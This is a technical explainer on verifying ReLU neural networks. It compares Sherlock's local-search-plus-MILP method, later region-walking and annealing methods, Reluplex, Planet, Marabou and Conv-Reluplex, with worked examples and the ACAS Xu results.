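The number of rounds is usually far below the worst case. In 2017, Dutta and colleagues counted the rounds on randomly generated networks with two to ten inputs and 20 to 250 units. They used δ = 0.001, so the theoretical limit is about a thousand rounds for every unit of output between the start and the maximum. Among the networks that Sherlock solved within 20 minutes, the average count was between 2 and 24, depending on network size and sparsity. The highest count for any network was 407. Local search, along with witnesses that happened to be well above their thresholds, evidently produced most of the increase in output.

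### What one local step does

The locally active region of x is the set of inputs that activate exactly the same units as x. F is affine there, so local search computes the slope at x and solves one LP to find the best input in the region, instead of moving upwards in small steps of a chosen length.

The slope comes from the chain rule. Let Dᵢ be the diagonal matrix that has a 1 for each active unit of hidden layer i and a 0 for each inactive one. Then

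∇F(x) = W_k D_k W_{k−1} … D₁ W₀.

At x = −0.5 in the running example, only h₂ is active. Its output weight is 1 and its input weight is −1, so the slope is −1. Running the network on x already shows which units are active, so finding the gradient takes little extra computation. The rule in the 2017 paper tests whether a unit's output is at least 0, which is true of every ReLU, so the test must be intended for the pre-activation.

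The region is defined by one linear inequality per unit. Each unit's pre-activation is affine in x throughout the region, and it must be at least 0 if the unit is active and at most 0 if it is inactive. An inactive unit's pre-activation is strictly below 0, but the LP also allows 0 because its feasible region must include the boundary. Allowing 0 is harmless because F is continuous.

The LP then maximises ∇F(x)·x′ over all x′ that satisfy these inequalities and Ax′ ≤ b. Its only variables are the network's inputs, and none of them are binary. In the example, the LP maximises −x′ for x′ between −1 and 0, which gives x′ = −1.

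The best input usually lies on the boundary of the region, where several regions meet. The 2018 version of Sherlock moves this input by a small random amount so that the next gradient comes from a neighbouring region. Dutta and colleagues say that small numerical errors in the LP solver have the same effect. The 2017 paper does not describe this move, and without it the search can stall if the arithmetic is exact.

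We can see how by flipping the sign of the second output weight in the example, so that y = 2h₁ − h₂. This function rises from −1 at x = −1 to 2 at x = 1. From x = −0.5, the first LP moves the search to x = 0, where both pre-activations are 0 and both units count as active. No other input has that pattern, so the locally active region is a single point. The next LP therefore returns x = 0, and the search ends with an output of 0. Moving to x = 0.001 would have put the search in the region where only h₁ is active, and the next LP would have reached x = 1.

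A random nudge can also land on a downward slope, so the search has to keep the best input it has found. In Sherlock, the search stops when a step gains too little, a step is too short, or the search reaches a preset number of steps. On a flat region, where the gradient is 0, every input solves the LP equally well, and local search makes no progress unless the nudge moves it out of that region.

Once an LP has found the best output in a region, any witness must lie in another region. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey that includes its own implementation of Sherlock, therefore describes the solver's task as finding a better point in another linear segment of the function.

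### One search tree instead of many

The 2017 version builds a new MILP for every call to the solver. It adds the constraint y ≥ û + δ, leaves out the objective and checks whether the program has a solution. Each call starts a new search, although the programs differ only in the value of û + δ.

The 2018 version builds a single MILP with y as its objective. The solver runs branch and cut until it finds a solution that meets the threshold, then pauses. After the next climb, it resumes the same tree with a higher threshold. It never needs to revisit discarded nodes, because each one either has no solution or has an upper bound below the old threshold, and therefore below the new one. When the solver exhausts the tree, the work from all earlier rounds counts towards the proof.

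### When local search pays for itself

A high threshold also lets the solver discard nodes sooner. Suppose M = 1.5 in the running example. The LP relaxation at the root gives an upper bound of 2.75. Fixing the first unit as active lowers the bound to 2.25, and fixing it as inactive lowers the bound to 1.25. After the first climb the threshold is 1.1, so the solver can't discard the inactive branch and may spend time exploring it. After the second climb the threshold is 2.1, so the solver can discard that branch without exploring it.

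With M = 10, the bounds on the same two branches are 5.5 and 6.5. Starting with the true maximum would not have let the solver discard either branch. Local search only saves work at nodes whose bounds are already close to the maximum. For the other nodes, the solver needs a tighter relaxation.

Dutta and colleagues express the trade-off as an inequality. Let N₁ be the number of nodes that the solver explores without local search, N₂ the total number it explores in all the calls of Sherlock's loop, and K the number of local searches. Let T_lp be the average time for one LP relaxation and T_loc the average time for one local search. Adding local search pays when

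N₁·T_lp > N₂·T_lp + K·T_loc.

Local search reduces the total time only if solving the N₁ − N₂ nodes it eliminates would have taken longer than the climbs. If one climb takes as long as 50 relaxations and the loop needs ten climbs, local search must eliminate more than 500 nodes. On a small network whose entire tree has 100 nodes, it would increase the total time.

Dutta and colleagues' measurements on a single processor core fit this pattern. The solver was faster without local search on the smaller of the 16 test networks and faster with it on the six largest, which have more than 1,000 units each. Local search cut the number of nodes explored from about 16,000 to 2,300 for a network with 2,292 units, and from about 150,000 to 15,000 for one with 3,057 units. Their table shows that Sherlock explored more nodes than the plain solver on one of the six, a network with 2,340 units (about 24,000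 compared with 19,000), although they write that it explored fewer on all six. On two of the 16 networks, the first climb happened to reach the global maximum and the relaxation at the root certified it, so the tree had a single node.

The inequality fits the results on 23 cores less well. Sherlock used less total processor time on 15 of the 16 networks but explored fewer nodes on only seven. On at least eight networks, it therefore used less processor time without exploring fewer nodes, which the inequality rules out if every relaxation takes equally long. Dutta and colleagues suggest that parallel threads explore unnecessary nodes. The tolerance may also explain part of the benefit on both machines. With δ = 0.05, Sherlock discards nodes whose bounds lie less than 0.05 above the best output found, while a solver computing the exact maximum has to explore them.

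### Later walks across linear regions

Other researchers have since developed the local search much further. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, lists five works from 2018 to 2022 that enumerate or traverse linear regions and optimise over them, and mentions a 2021 method that alternates gradient steps with an LP in the current region. Much of this research has a different purpose from verification. For example, a company might train a network to predict a power plant's output from its settings, then search for the settings with the highest predicted output. The company only needs a good answer, without proof that it is the best.

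In *Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling*, Perakis and Tsiourvas (2022) start with a method that repeatedly samples a new input, solves the LP for the region around it and records the result. Their enhanced version continues from the LP's solution. Some units have a pre-activation of 0 there because several regions meet at that point. The method gives binary variables only to these units, keeps the others fixed, and solves the resulting small MILP to find the best input in all the regions that touch the point. It repeats this until no adjoining region contains an input with a higher output.

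The two versions can perform very differently. If the running example also has the narrow spike at x = 0.9 from the earlier discussion of sampling, the simple method finds the top of the spike only when a sample lands on the spike itself, which happens about once in a million samples. The enhanced method finds it from any sample between 0 and 0.9, an interval that makes up 45% of P. The first LP leads uphill to the foot of the spike, and the small MILP then covers the spike's rising side.

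Perakis and Tsiourvas tested each method for one hour on randomly initialised networks with 100 units per layer. With one hidden layer, the enhanced method always did at least as well as the best MILP formulation. With two hidden layers and 20 or more inputs, it always found the highest output, between 4% and 23% above the best from any of four MILP formulations. Some of those formulations found no solution within the hour on some networks. When the solver started from the result of 1,000 runs of the simple method, every formulation had a solution on every network, and outputs rose on average by 4% for a plain MILP and by 23% for one with the cuts of Anderson and colleagues. This is close to what Sherlock does, except that the solver gets a solution from local search only once, at the start. On a few networks, the solver ended with a lower output than it had reached without this starting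 solution.

Perakis and Tsiourvas also prove two probabilistic guarantees. The first is that the best output found converges to the maximum with probability 1 as the number of samples grows without limit. The second gives the number of samples needed for a given accuracy, assuming that the maxima of randomly chosen regions follow a smooth probability distribution near the top. This assumption can hold only approximately, because a network has finitely many regions and their maxima therefore take finitely many values. If a share p of P's volume leads the search to the global maximum, the probability that N samples all miss it is exactly (1 − p)^N. But p is unknown in general, and for the simple method it is one millionth in the spike example.

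The small MILPs become slow to solve in wide networks, where many units can be at 0 at once. Tong, Cai and Serra (2024), in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks*, therefore return to solving one LP per region, as in Sherlock, but cross the boundary in a fixed direction instead of a random one. If an LP moves the search from x₀ to x₁, the next region is the one containing x₁ + 0.01(x₁ − x₀). The idea is that slopes usually change little between neighbouring regions, so a direction that led uphill probably still does. To find starting points, they solve the LP relaxation of the whole network, then force one unit at a time into the opposite state and solve it again.

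A fixed step can jump over a small region. In the spike example, a walk from x = 0.5 reaches the foot of the spike at about 0.9, steps another 0.004 and lands on the far side. It then continues to x = 1 and returns 2. Tong, Cai and Serra's preliminary tests suggested that their step was small enough for the networks they studied.

The faster step allowed many more walks. The table below shows the average number each method completed in one hour on networks with random weights.

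| Hidden layers × units per layer | Inputs | Walks with LPs | Walks with small MILPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 10 | 2,882 | 2,562 |
| 1 × 500 | 100 | 80 | 4.4 |
| 2 × 500 | 100 | 25.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 × 500 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Over all network sizes, the LP walk found an output at least 1% higher than the method of Perakis and Tsiourvas in 64.4% of cases, and their method beat the LP walk by that margin in 12.2%. Compared with Gurobi on the full MILP, the figures were 55.1% and 12.4%. Tong, Cai and Serra also tested a trained MNIST classifier with two layers of 500 units. For 50 images, they looked for the small change that most favours a particular wrong digit. The LP walk did better than Gurobi by at least 1% on 68% of the images and worse by that margin on 30%. On 10% of the images, the LP walk found a change that made the network misclassify the image and Gurobi found none.

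Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) drop the LP as well in a follow-up with the same main title, *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*. They take plain gradient steps, project any step that leaves P back into it, and restart near the best input so far when progress slows. In one variant, the step length adapts to the estimated size of the current linear region. They tested 36 network sizes, with up to eight layers of 10,000 units, using 20 random networks per size and two hours per run. The gradient methods found better outputs overall, especially in deep networks, and the LP walk led only in the three combinations with the least depth and width. The LP walk did relatively better in longer runs because each of its steps is slower but achieves more. The two hours exclude tuning the gradient methods, which by the published settings took nearly 19 hours for each method and network size.

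As networks grow, then, many quick steps work better than a few thorough ones. Any of these searches could be used for step 2 of Sherlock's algorithm, because the proof requires only that the search return an input in P that is no worse than its starting point. They could not replace step 3 because, as Anderson and colleagues observed in 2018, methods that only find good solutions cannot guarantee robustness, which also requires a bound from the other side. A faster search also does little to shorten the last solver call, which has to search the whole remaining tree however quickly the local search found û. For a network with eight layers of 10,000 units, that call could involve up to 80,000 binary variables.

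### Simulated annealing

*A Simple Algorithm for Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Rojas, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) estimates output ranges without using the network's weights. Its method, first published in 2024, is a form of simulated annealing for inputs confined to a box. To find a minimum, it repeatedly proposes a random move from the current input. If the move would leave the box, the method reflects it back inside. It always accepts a move that lowers the output, and it accepts a move that raises the output by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), so the search can escape a local minimum. The "temperature" T falls over time, which makes such upward moves rarer, and the method reports the lowest output it has visited.

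This works for any kind of network, including those with activation functions that a MILP can only approximate. Rojas and colleagues justify ignoring the gradient by describing the network as a black box where only the outputs can be observed. In verification the weights are normally available, so the chain rule can give the gradient with little more computation than one evaluation.

Like sampling, the method can err only by reporting a range that is too narrow, which is the unsafe direction. Rojas and colleagues prove that its output converges in probability to the true minimum as the number of steps goes to infinity. Random sampling has the same kind of guarantee, and Rojas and colleagues don't derive a convergence rate that a user could use to decide when to stop.

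Their experiments do not show how close the method came to the networks' true minima. They trained residual networks, in which each layer's input is added to its output, to imitate test functions with known minima, then checked whether annealing on the network found the minimum of the original function. For the Ackley function, whose minimum is 0, the search approached 0. But that network differed from the function by 1.0 on average, measured on a slightly larger square than the one searched, so its own minimum could lie well away from 0. The networks in these tests use ReLUs, and adding a layer's input to its output is linear, so a MILP can encode them exactly. One solver call, searching for an output at least δ below the lowest one found, would either certify the estimate to within δ or produce an input that refutes it.

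## How does Reluplex answer the same question?

Reluplex decides whether any input in P produces an output that meets given linear constraints, for example y ≥ 2.1. Sherlock's loop sends the same kind of question to a MILP solver. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for LPs, to handle ReLUs directly, so it needs no binary variables or big-M constant.

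### SMT solvers and the simplex method

Reluplex is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver. An SMT solver takes a logical formula and looks for values that make it true. In linear arithmetic, the formula joins linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". Most SMT solvers divide the work between two programs. A SAT solver, which handles pure true-or-false logic, chooses which inequalities should hold. A theory solver then checks whether any real numbers satisfy all of them. If none do, the SAT solver makes another choice. The SMT solver returns SAT with values that satisfy the formula, or UNSAT if there are none.

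A ReLU with pre-activation a and output z fits this format as "either a ≥ 0 and z = a, or a ≤ 0 and z = 0". But the SAT solver has to pick a case for every unit, which can mean trying every activation pattern. Katz and colleagues found that solvers come close to this worst case in practice, so the approach works only for very small networks. They therefore made "z = max(a, 0)" a basic statement of the theory. The theory solver handles this statement directly and triggers a case split only when it can't make progress otherwise.

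Reluplex's theory solver builds on the simplex method. Every variable has a lower and an upper bound, and a table of equations, called the tableau, expresses some variables (the basic variables) in terms of the rest. The method keeps a value for each variable, and these values always satisfy the equations but may violate the bounds.

If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, the method changes its value and recalculates the basic variables, a step called an update. It can't change a basic variable directly, so it first solves that variable's equation for one of the non-basic variables and swaps their roles, a step called a pivot. The search ends with SAT when every value is within its bounds. It ends with UNSAT when a basic variable is out of bounds and no variable in its equation can change in a way that would bring it closer to them. An LP solver would normally go on to optimise, but Reluplex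 only needs a solution.

### Repairing ReLUs instead of choosing cases

Reluplex gives each unit two variables, a and z, and lets z temporarily differ from max(a, 0). It first repairs all violated bounds. Then it picks a unit where z differs from max(a, 0) and changes either a or z to remove the difference, pivoting first if necessary. This may push other variables out of bounds, so the cycle repeats.

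In the running example, suppose the question is whether y can reach 1.5. The equations are a₁ = x, a₂ = −x and y = 2h₁ + h₂, and all values start at 0. (The published version adds an extra variable for each equation, which makes no difference here.)

| Step | x | a₁ | h₁ | a₂ | h₂ | y | Still violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y ≥ 1.5 |
| Pivot y with h₁, set y = 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | h₁ = max(a₁, 0) |
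| Pivot a₁ with x, set a₁ = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 | 1.5 | nothing |

Reluplex returns SAT with x = 0.75 without having to fix which units are active. Unlike Sherlock's local search, which moves between real inputs and their true outputs, Reluplex can pass through combinations the network never produces, such as x = 0 with y = 1.5 in the middle row.

Repairs alone can't settle every question. Suppose the constraint is y ≥ 2.1, and interval arithmetic has already shown that h₁ and h₂ are at most 1. Similar steps lead to h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0.1 and x = 1. But a₂ = −1, so h₂ should be 0. Setting h₂ to 0 raises h₁ to 1.05, which is above its bound, and lowering h₁ to 1 raises h₂ to 0.1 again, so the repairs could repeat forever.

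Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each unit and splits the unit when the count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. One branch requires a ≥ 0 and the other a ≤ 0. Here one split, on the second unit, is enough. If the unit is inactive, h₂ = 0 and y = 2h₁ ≤ 2. If it is active, x ≤ 0, so h₁ = 0 and y = h₂ ≤ 1. y cannot reach 2.1 in either branch, so the answer is UNSAT.

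Katz and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete. Pivots rewrite the equations without changing their solutions, and the two branches of a split cover all cases, so a true solution always remains in some branch. To show completeness, they point out that splitting every unit at the start would leave only ordinary simplex problems. The version with a repair limit also terminates, because it can postpone each split only a fixed number of times.

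### Deriving bounds and skipping branches

Much of Reluplex's speed comes from the bounds it derives as it runs. It applies interval arithmetic to the equations in the tableau, and if the new limits show that a unit is always active or always inactive, it never has to split that unit. Pivoting keeps changing the equations, so they can link variables that a pass through the layers would treat separately. In the example, the second pivot turned a₂ = −x into a₂ = −a₁. If a split then requires a₁ ≥ 0, this equation gives a₂ ≤ 0, so the other unit is inactive and needs no split. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units was enough to fix the rest as active or inactive.

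Sometimes the derived bounds contradict each other because a variable's lower bound is above its upper bound. Reluplex then has to undo a split, so it checks which split caused the contradiction. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused it, Reluplex can undo the last three immediately, since no choice in them could have removed the contradiction. SAT solvers have long used this technique, called conflict analysis.

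Another shortcut helps only with finding solutions. If a unit's pre-activation can fall only slightly below 0, Reluplex can treat the unit as active and ignore the few inputs where it is inactive. Any solution found this way is genuine, but if Reluplex returns UNSAT, a solution may still exist among the ignored inputs.

### From yes or no to a range

Bisection lets a yes-or-no solver estimate an output range. In the running example, interval arithmetic bounds the output between 0 and 3, so the search for the maximum starts with that interval. Each query tests whether the output can reach the midpoint of the remaining interval. The maximum is at least the midpoint if the solver returns SAT, and below it if the solver returns UNSAT.

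| Query | Answer | The maximum lies between |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 1.5 | SAT | 1.5 and 3 |
| y ≥ 2.25 | UNSAT | 1.5 and 2.25 |
| y ≥ 1.875 | SAT | 1.875 and 2.25 |
| y ≥ 2.0625 | UNSAT | 1.875 and 2.0625 |
| y ≥ 1.96875 | SAT | 1.96875 and 2.0625 |

After five queries the interval is less than 0.1 wide, so u = 2.0625 is a valid upper bound for δ = 0.1. In general, bisection needs about log₂(w/δ) queries for a starting interval of width w. With w = 3 and δ = 0.001, bisection takes 12 queries, whereas Sherlock's loop could in theory need thousands.

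In practice, bisection can take more work than Sherlock, because each UNSAT answer requires a proof that covers all of P. Two of the five queries returned UNSAT, whereas Sherlock needs only one such proof, for its last threshold. Adding local search to bisection doesn't remove this disadvantage. A climb from the first witness, x = 0.75, would reach the maximum of 2 at once, but bisection would then need four more queries, all UNSAT, to shrink the interval from [2, 3] to [2, 2.0625], while asking directly about 2.1 would take one query. Bisection is better when local search is stuck far below the maximum, because each query halves the remaining uncertainty whatever the answer.

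### Reluplex on ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, which tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. The original design looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, and the developers worried about fitting that into certified aircraft hardware. The prototype replaces the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network covers one of five previous advisories combined with one of nine values for the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

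The inputs of each network are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed) and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Reluplex searched for violations of ten properties, so UNSAT means that the property holds. Times and splits in the table are totals over the networks in each row.

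| Property | Networks | Result | Hours | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 41 | holds | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
| | 4 | timeout | | |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the highest score | 1 | holds | 0.1 | 88,388 |
| | 35 | violated | 22.9 | 284,515 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | holds | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, moving away: never "clear" | 42 | holds | 3.5 | 23,940 |
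| 5. Intruder near, from the left: "strong right" | 1 | holds | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | holds | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9. Intruder near, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | holds | 27.7 | 227,002 |
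| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | holds | 5.5 | 88,520 |

Testing Property 1 only requires checking whether the upper end of one score's output range exceeds 1,500. The other properties compare scores, and a range estimator can handle them by bounding the differences between scores.

Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 cases in about ten days of total computing time. The 41 proofs of property 1 took an average of 37,000 splits each, compared with 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable activation patterns. The greatest depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks in each row, was at most 69, although each network has 300 ReLUs that could be split. The size of the input set strongly affected the running time. Property 7, which covers every direction, every heading and the full range of speeds and distances, timed out, while properties 3 and 4, which confine the intruder to a small region ahead, took minutes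 per network.

A violation doesn't always mean the network is at fault. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. For property 8, Reluplex found an input where the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

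The team also tested whether small changes to five chosen inputs could change the advisory of one network. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 per coordinate could do so, and about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. Another input was safe for changes of up to 0.025 but not up to 0.05, and bisection could narrow down the largest safe change between those values. A stronger property limits how much the outputs can differ for any two nearby inputs. Checking it requires two copies of the network in one query, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and Reluplex could prove it only for small networks.

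Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time, so its proofs hold only as far as rounding errors did no harm.

### Planet assigns states to the units first

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presents an SMT-style verifier called Planet. While Reluplex postpones choosing whether a unit is active, Planet's SAT solver makes these choices explicitly, one unit at a time. After each choice, an LP solver checks whether any input can still satisfy the constraints. If none can, the SAT solver backtracks.

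The LP approximates the whole network by replacing every undecided ReLU with its triangle relaxation. Fixing the states of even a few ReLUs can therefore rule out a branch or force the states of others. This forcing resembles unit propagation in SAT solving, where, when a clause has only one literal left, that literal must be true.

When an LP has no solution, Planet adds a clause to the SAT solver's formula to rule out the conflict. For example, if the LP shows that units 3 and 17 can't both be active, Planet adds "unit 3 is inactive or unit 17 is inactive", and the solver never tries that combination again, whatever it chooses for the other units. Short clauses are the most useful because they exclude more patterns. A clause about two units excludes a quarter of all patterns, while a clause about 20 units excludes about one in a million. Ehlers therefore uses elastic filtering to search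 for a small subset of the constraints that conflict on their own.

The query y ≥ 2.1 shows why the relaxation matters. While a unit is undecided, Reluplex's linear constraints are z ≥ a, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ u, where u is the upper bound on the pre-activation. In the running example, x = 0, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.1 satisfy these constraints and give y = 2.1, so Reluplex must split a unit before it can decide the query. Planet's triangle relaxation excludes this point. Here it is the same as the MILP's relaxation for M = 1, which limits y to 2, so Planet returns UNSAT before choosing any states.

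### SMT solving as branch and bound

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) argue in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that Reluplex and Planet are both special cases of branch and bound, although they look quite different from a MILP solver. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) develop the argument further in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*.

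They first turn every property into the claim that a single output is always positive. For the claim y < 2.1, one extra layer computes 2.1 − y. If the minimum of this new output is positive, the claim holds, and the minimum is its margin, here 0.1. Properties that contain "and" or "or" need extra units that compute a minimum or maximum. These units let a single run handle a property that Katz and colleagues would have split into several queries.

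Branch and bound finds this minimum as a MILP solver does, by splitting the problem and discarding subproblems based on their bounds. To answer only yes or no, it can start as if it had already found an output of 0. It then discards every subproblem with a positive lower bound and stops as soon as it finds an input with a negative output, which is a counterexample.

Bunel and colleagues describe a branch-and-bound method by three choices: which subproblem to examine next, how to split it and how to bound it. In Reluplex and Planet, splitting a unit corresponds to fixing its binary variable in a MILP, and an infeasible relaxation corresponds to a lower bound above 0. Reluplex searches for a counterexample through its repairs, which play a role similar to Sherlock's local search. Planet has no such search and reports a counterexample only when every unit has a state.

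The argument is convincing about the structure of the search, but there are real differences between these tools and a MILP solver. One is the relaxation, though this doesn't separate SMT from MILP in general, because Planet uses the same triangle relaxation as a MILP with separate bounds for each unit, while Reluplex uses a looser one. A MILP solver can also add cutting planes. Bunel and colleagues also suggest tightening the relaxation by recalculating the bounds on all pre-activations after each split, which Planet doesn't do for the whole network. The extra LPs take time, however, and on some problems it is better to update only a few layers.

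The tools also differ in how they choose the next unit to split. Reluplex first splits units that it has repaired often, Planet has no rule for ranking them, and a MILP solver picks a binary variable with a fractional value. Bunel and colleagues propose splitting the input set instead when there are few inputs. In the running example, dividing [−1, 1] at 0 settles both units. Input splitting works poorly for images because halving the range of one pixel out of hundreds changes little.

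Calling Reluplex and Planet special cases of branch and bound is accurate for their splitting and bounding, but not for their conflict learning. Bunel and colleagues mention that both tools use conflict analysis, but their branch-and-bound algorithm has no step for it and discards subproblems only because of their bounds. A clause learned in one branch can rule out parts of many others, which a bound on a single subproblem can't do.

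The remaining difference is that a MILP solver can search for the maximum directly, while a decision procedure such as Reluplex checks a given threshold. If the MILP solver runs out of time, it can still report the best bound it has proved. A decision procedure that runs out of time on y ≥ 2.1 adds nothing to what earlier queries established about the maximum. But its fixed threshold lets it discard branches from the start, and it can stop at the first counterexample. Sherlock's 2018 version combines the two approaches by optimising but pausing whenever an output passes the threshold.

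### Marabou

Katz, Barrett and others rewrote Reluplex from scratch as Marabou, released in 2019. The first version still used the Reluplex procedure, with its own LP engine and only limited reasoning about the network's layers. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how much has changed since then.

A preprocessor first simplifies the query's constraints and propagates bounds. It also prepares each unit for splitting by adding a variable s = z − a with s ≥ 0. To split on a unit, the solver sets an upper bound of 0 on s for the active case, or on z for the inactive case. This changes only bounds and adds no equations, so the solver doesn't have to rebuild its tableau. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, this more than halves the running time of the simplex engine.

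Marabou adds a network-level reasoner, which reconstructs the layers from the constraints and computes bounds layer by layer. Reluplex treated the network as one large collection of equations. The reasoner offers seven methods, from interval arithmetic to the LP and MILP calculations of Tjeng and colleagues. The default method passes linear expressions from layer to layer instead of numbers, so it keeps some of the relationships that interval arithmetic discards. Marabou repeats this analysis whenever the search reaches a new state, much as Bunel and colleagues recommended.

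Marabou's default repair procedure has also changed. It is now DeepSoI, which adds up how far all the units are from satisfying their ReLU constraints and tries to reduce this total to 0. In the middle row of the earlier table, for example, h₁ = 0.75 where it should be 0, so the total is 0.75. Reluplex repairs one unit at a time and may undo its own progress, whereas DeepSoI takes all the violations into account. It makes partly random moves among the solutions of the linear relaxation, and if the total doesn't reach 0, it splits the unit that has the greatest effect on the total. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms the Reluplex procedure. Failing to reach 0 doesn't prove UNSAT, because the total can have local minima, so every branch must still be shown to be infeasible.

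Marabou can also divide a query among several processors. By default, it splits the input set if there are ten inputs or fewer, and otherwise it splits units. Alternatively, each processor can try the whole query with different random choices, which helps because DeepSoI's running time depends partly on those choices. On 745 queries from four applications, version 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median memory use fell from 604 MB to 57 MB.

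Marabou also shows how the boundary between SMT and MILP has blurred. It has a mode that runs its preprocessing and bound analysis, then translates the query into a MILP and passes it to Gurobi. Wu and colleagues included this mode because Gurobi and Marabou's own search tend to do well on different problems. Full conflict-driven clause learning, the technique most typical of SAT and SMT solvers, was still in development in 2024, so Marabou 2.0 relied more on layer-by-layer bounds and optimisation than on learning from conflicts.

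### Conv-Reluplex

*Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the original Reluplex to image classifiers with convolutional layers, which compute the same weighted sum over many small patches of an image. Pooling layers then shrink the result, and fully connected layers classify the image. The paper cites no research after 2018 and does not compare its method with Marabou.

Conv-Reluplex runs an image through the convolutional and pooling layers and stores the resulting numbers, called features. It then sets a range around each feature and uses Reluplex to check whether the fully connected layers would assign a different class to any combination of values within those ranges. For one handwritten 6, no other class was possible when each feature could change by up to 0.2. At 0.3 the classifier could output 5, and at 0.5 it could also output 8.

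These results do not show that the classifier is robust to changes in the image. A small change in the pixels might move the features by more than 0.2, and the method does not rule this out. Interval arithmetic on the earlier layers could bound how far the features move, though it would overestimate the distance somewhat. A counterexample may also be a combination of features that no image produces.

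Conv-Reluplex tries to turn each counterexample into an image by working backwards through the layers. For a convolutional layer, it solves an LP and discards the counterexample if the LP has no solution. For a pooling layer that keeps the largest of several values, it lowers every value that exceeds the target to the target. With the values 1, 1, 5 and 6 and a target of 4, this correctly gives 1, 1, 4 and 4. But if the target is 7, the rule changes nothing and the maximum stays at 6. The resulting image then doesn't reproduce the counterexample, so one has to run the network to check the image's class. The LP also doesn't require the new image to be close to the original, and the published examples contain visible noise.

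Training on such images did improve the classifier. The original misclassified every generated test image. After training on 300 other generated images mixed with ordinary ones, it classified 99.65% of the test images correctly, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 94.98% to 94.89%. Xu, Li and colleagues also report fewer possible misclassifications within the same feature distance of 0.6. However, retraining can change the scale of the features, so the same distance may correspond to different changes in the image.

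Verification can in principle be done without working backwards. A convolution is a weighted sum, so Marabou and the MILP encodings can represent it exactly, and both can also represent a maximum. A single query about the input pixels can therefore cover the whole classifier, though it then includes all the ReLUs of the convolutional layers.

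## Which approach was faster, and on what?

The early papers on Reluplex and Sherlock reached different conclusions about how well a MILP solver handles neural networks. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi eight problems on networks with 300 ReLUs, and it failed to solve five of them within four hours. A year later, Dutta and colleagues used the same solver to maximise the outputs of networks with more than 3,000 ReLUs. Each team's tool performed best in that team's experiments.

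All the timings below date from 2017 to 2020. Solvers, machines and verifiers have changed since then, so the timings are not a sound basis for choosing a tool today. They still help explain why two careful teams reached opposite conclusions about the same technique.

### Eight queries about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues picked two of the 45 ACAS Xu networks arbitrarily. In each of eight queries, they checked whether some input makes a chosen output at least a fixed constant, and the true answer was always "yes". Besides Gurobi, they ran four general-purpose SMT solvers.

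| Solver | Queries solved | Times (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 8, 2, 7, 7, 93, 4, 7, 9 |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Yices | 2 | 1, 37 |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040, 9,780 |
| CVC4 and Z3 | 0 | |

Gurobi solved three queries, all faster than Reluplex. According to its logs, it finished quickly whenever it could avoid splitting into cases and otherwise ran out of time. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to slow exact arithmetic and the lack of direct support for ReLUs.

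The MILP they gave to Gurobi was weak. It used two binary variables per unit, one for "active" and one for "inactive", that had to add up to 1. This is clumsy but harmless, since a solver can eliminate one of the two. The constant M is a bigger problem. The appendix calls it "very large" and says it can be regarded as infinity, whereas Dutta and colleagues computed M from the network by interval arithmetic.

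The encoding also puts M where it isn't needed. A ReLU's output z is never below its pre-activation a, so the constraint z ≥ a needs no M. Katz and colleagues wrote z ≥ a − Mt instead, where t is 1 for an inactive unit. Both versions are correct when t is 0 or 1, but they differ in the LP relaxation. Take M = 1,000 and a unit with a = 1, whose true output is 1. The relaxation with z ≥ a allows any output from 1 to 500.5. With the extra M, t = 0.001 is enough to allow an output of 0 as well, so the relaxation barely constrains the unit until the solver fixes its state. Gurobi's preprocessing can tighten such constants to some extent, so it is hard to tell how much the extra M slowed the solver.

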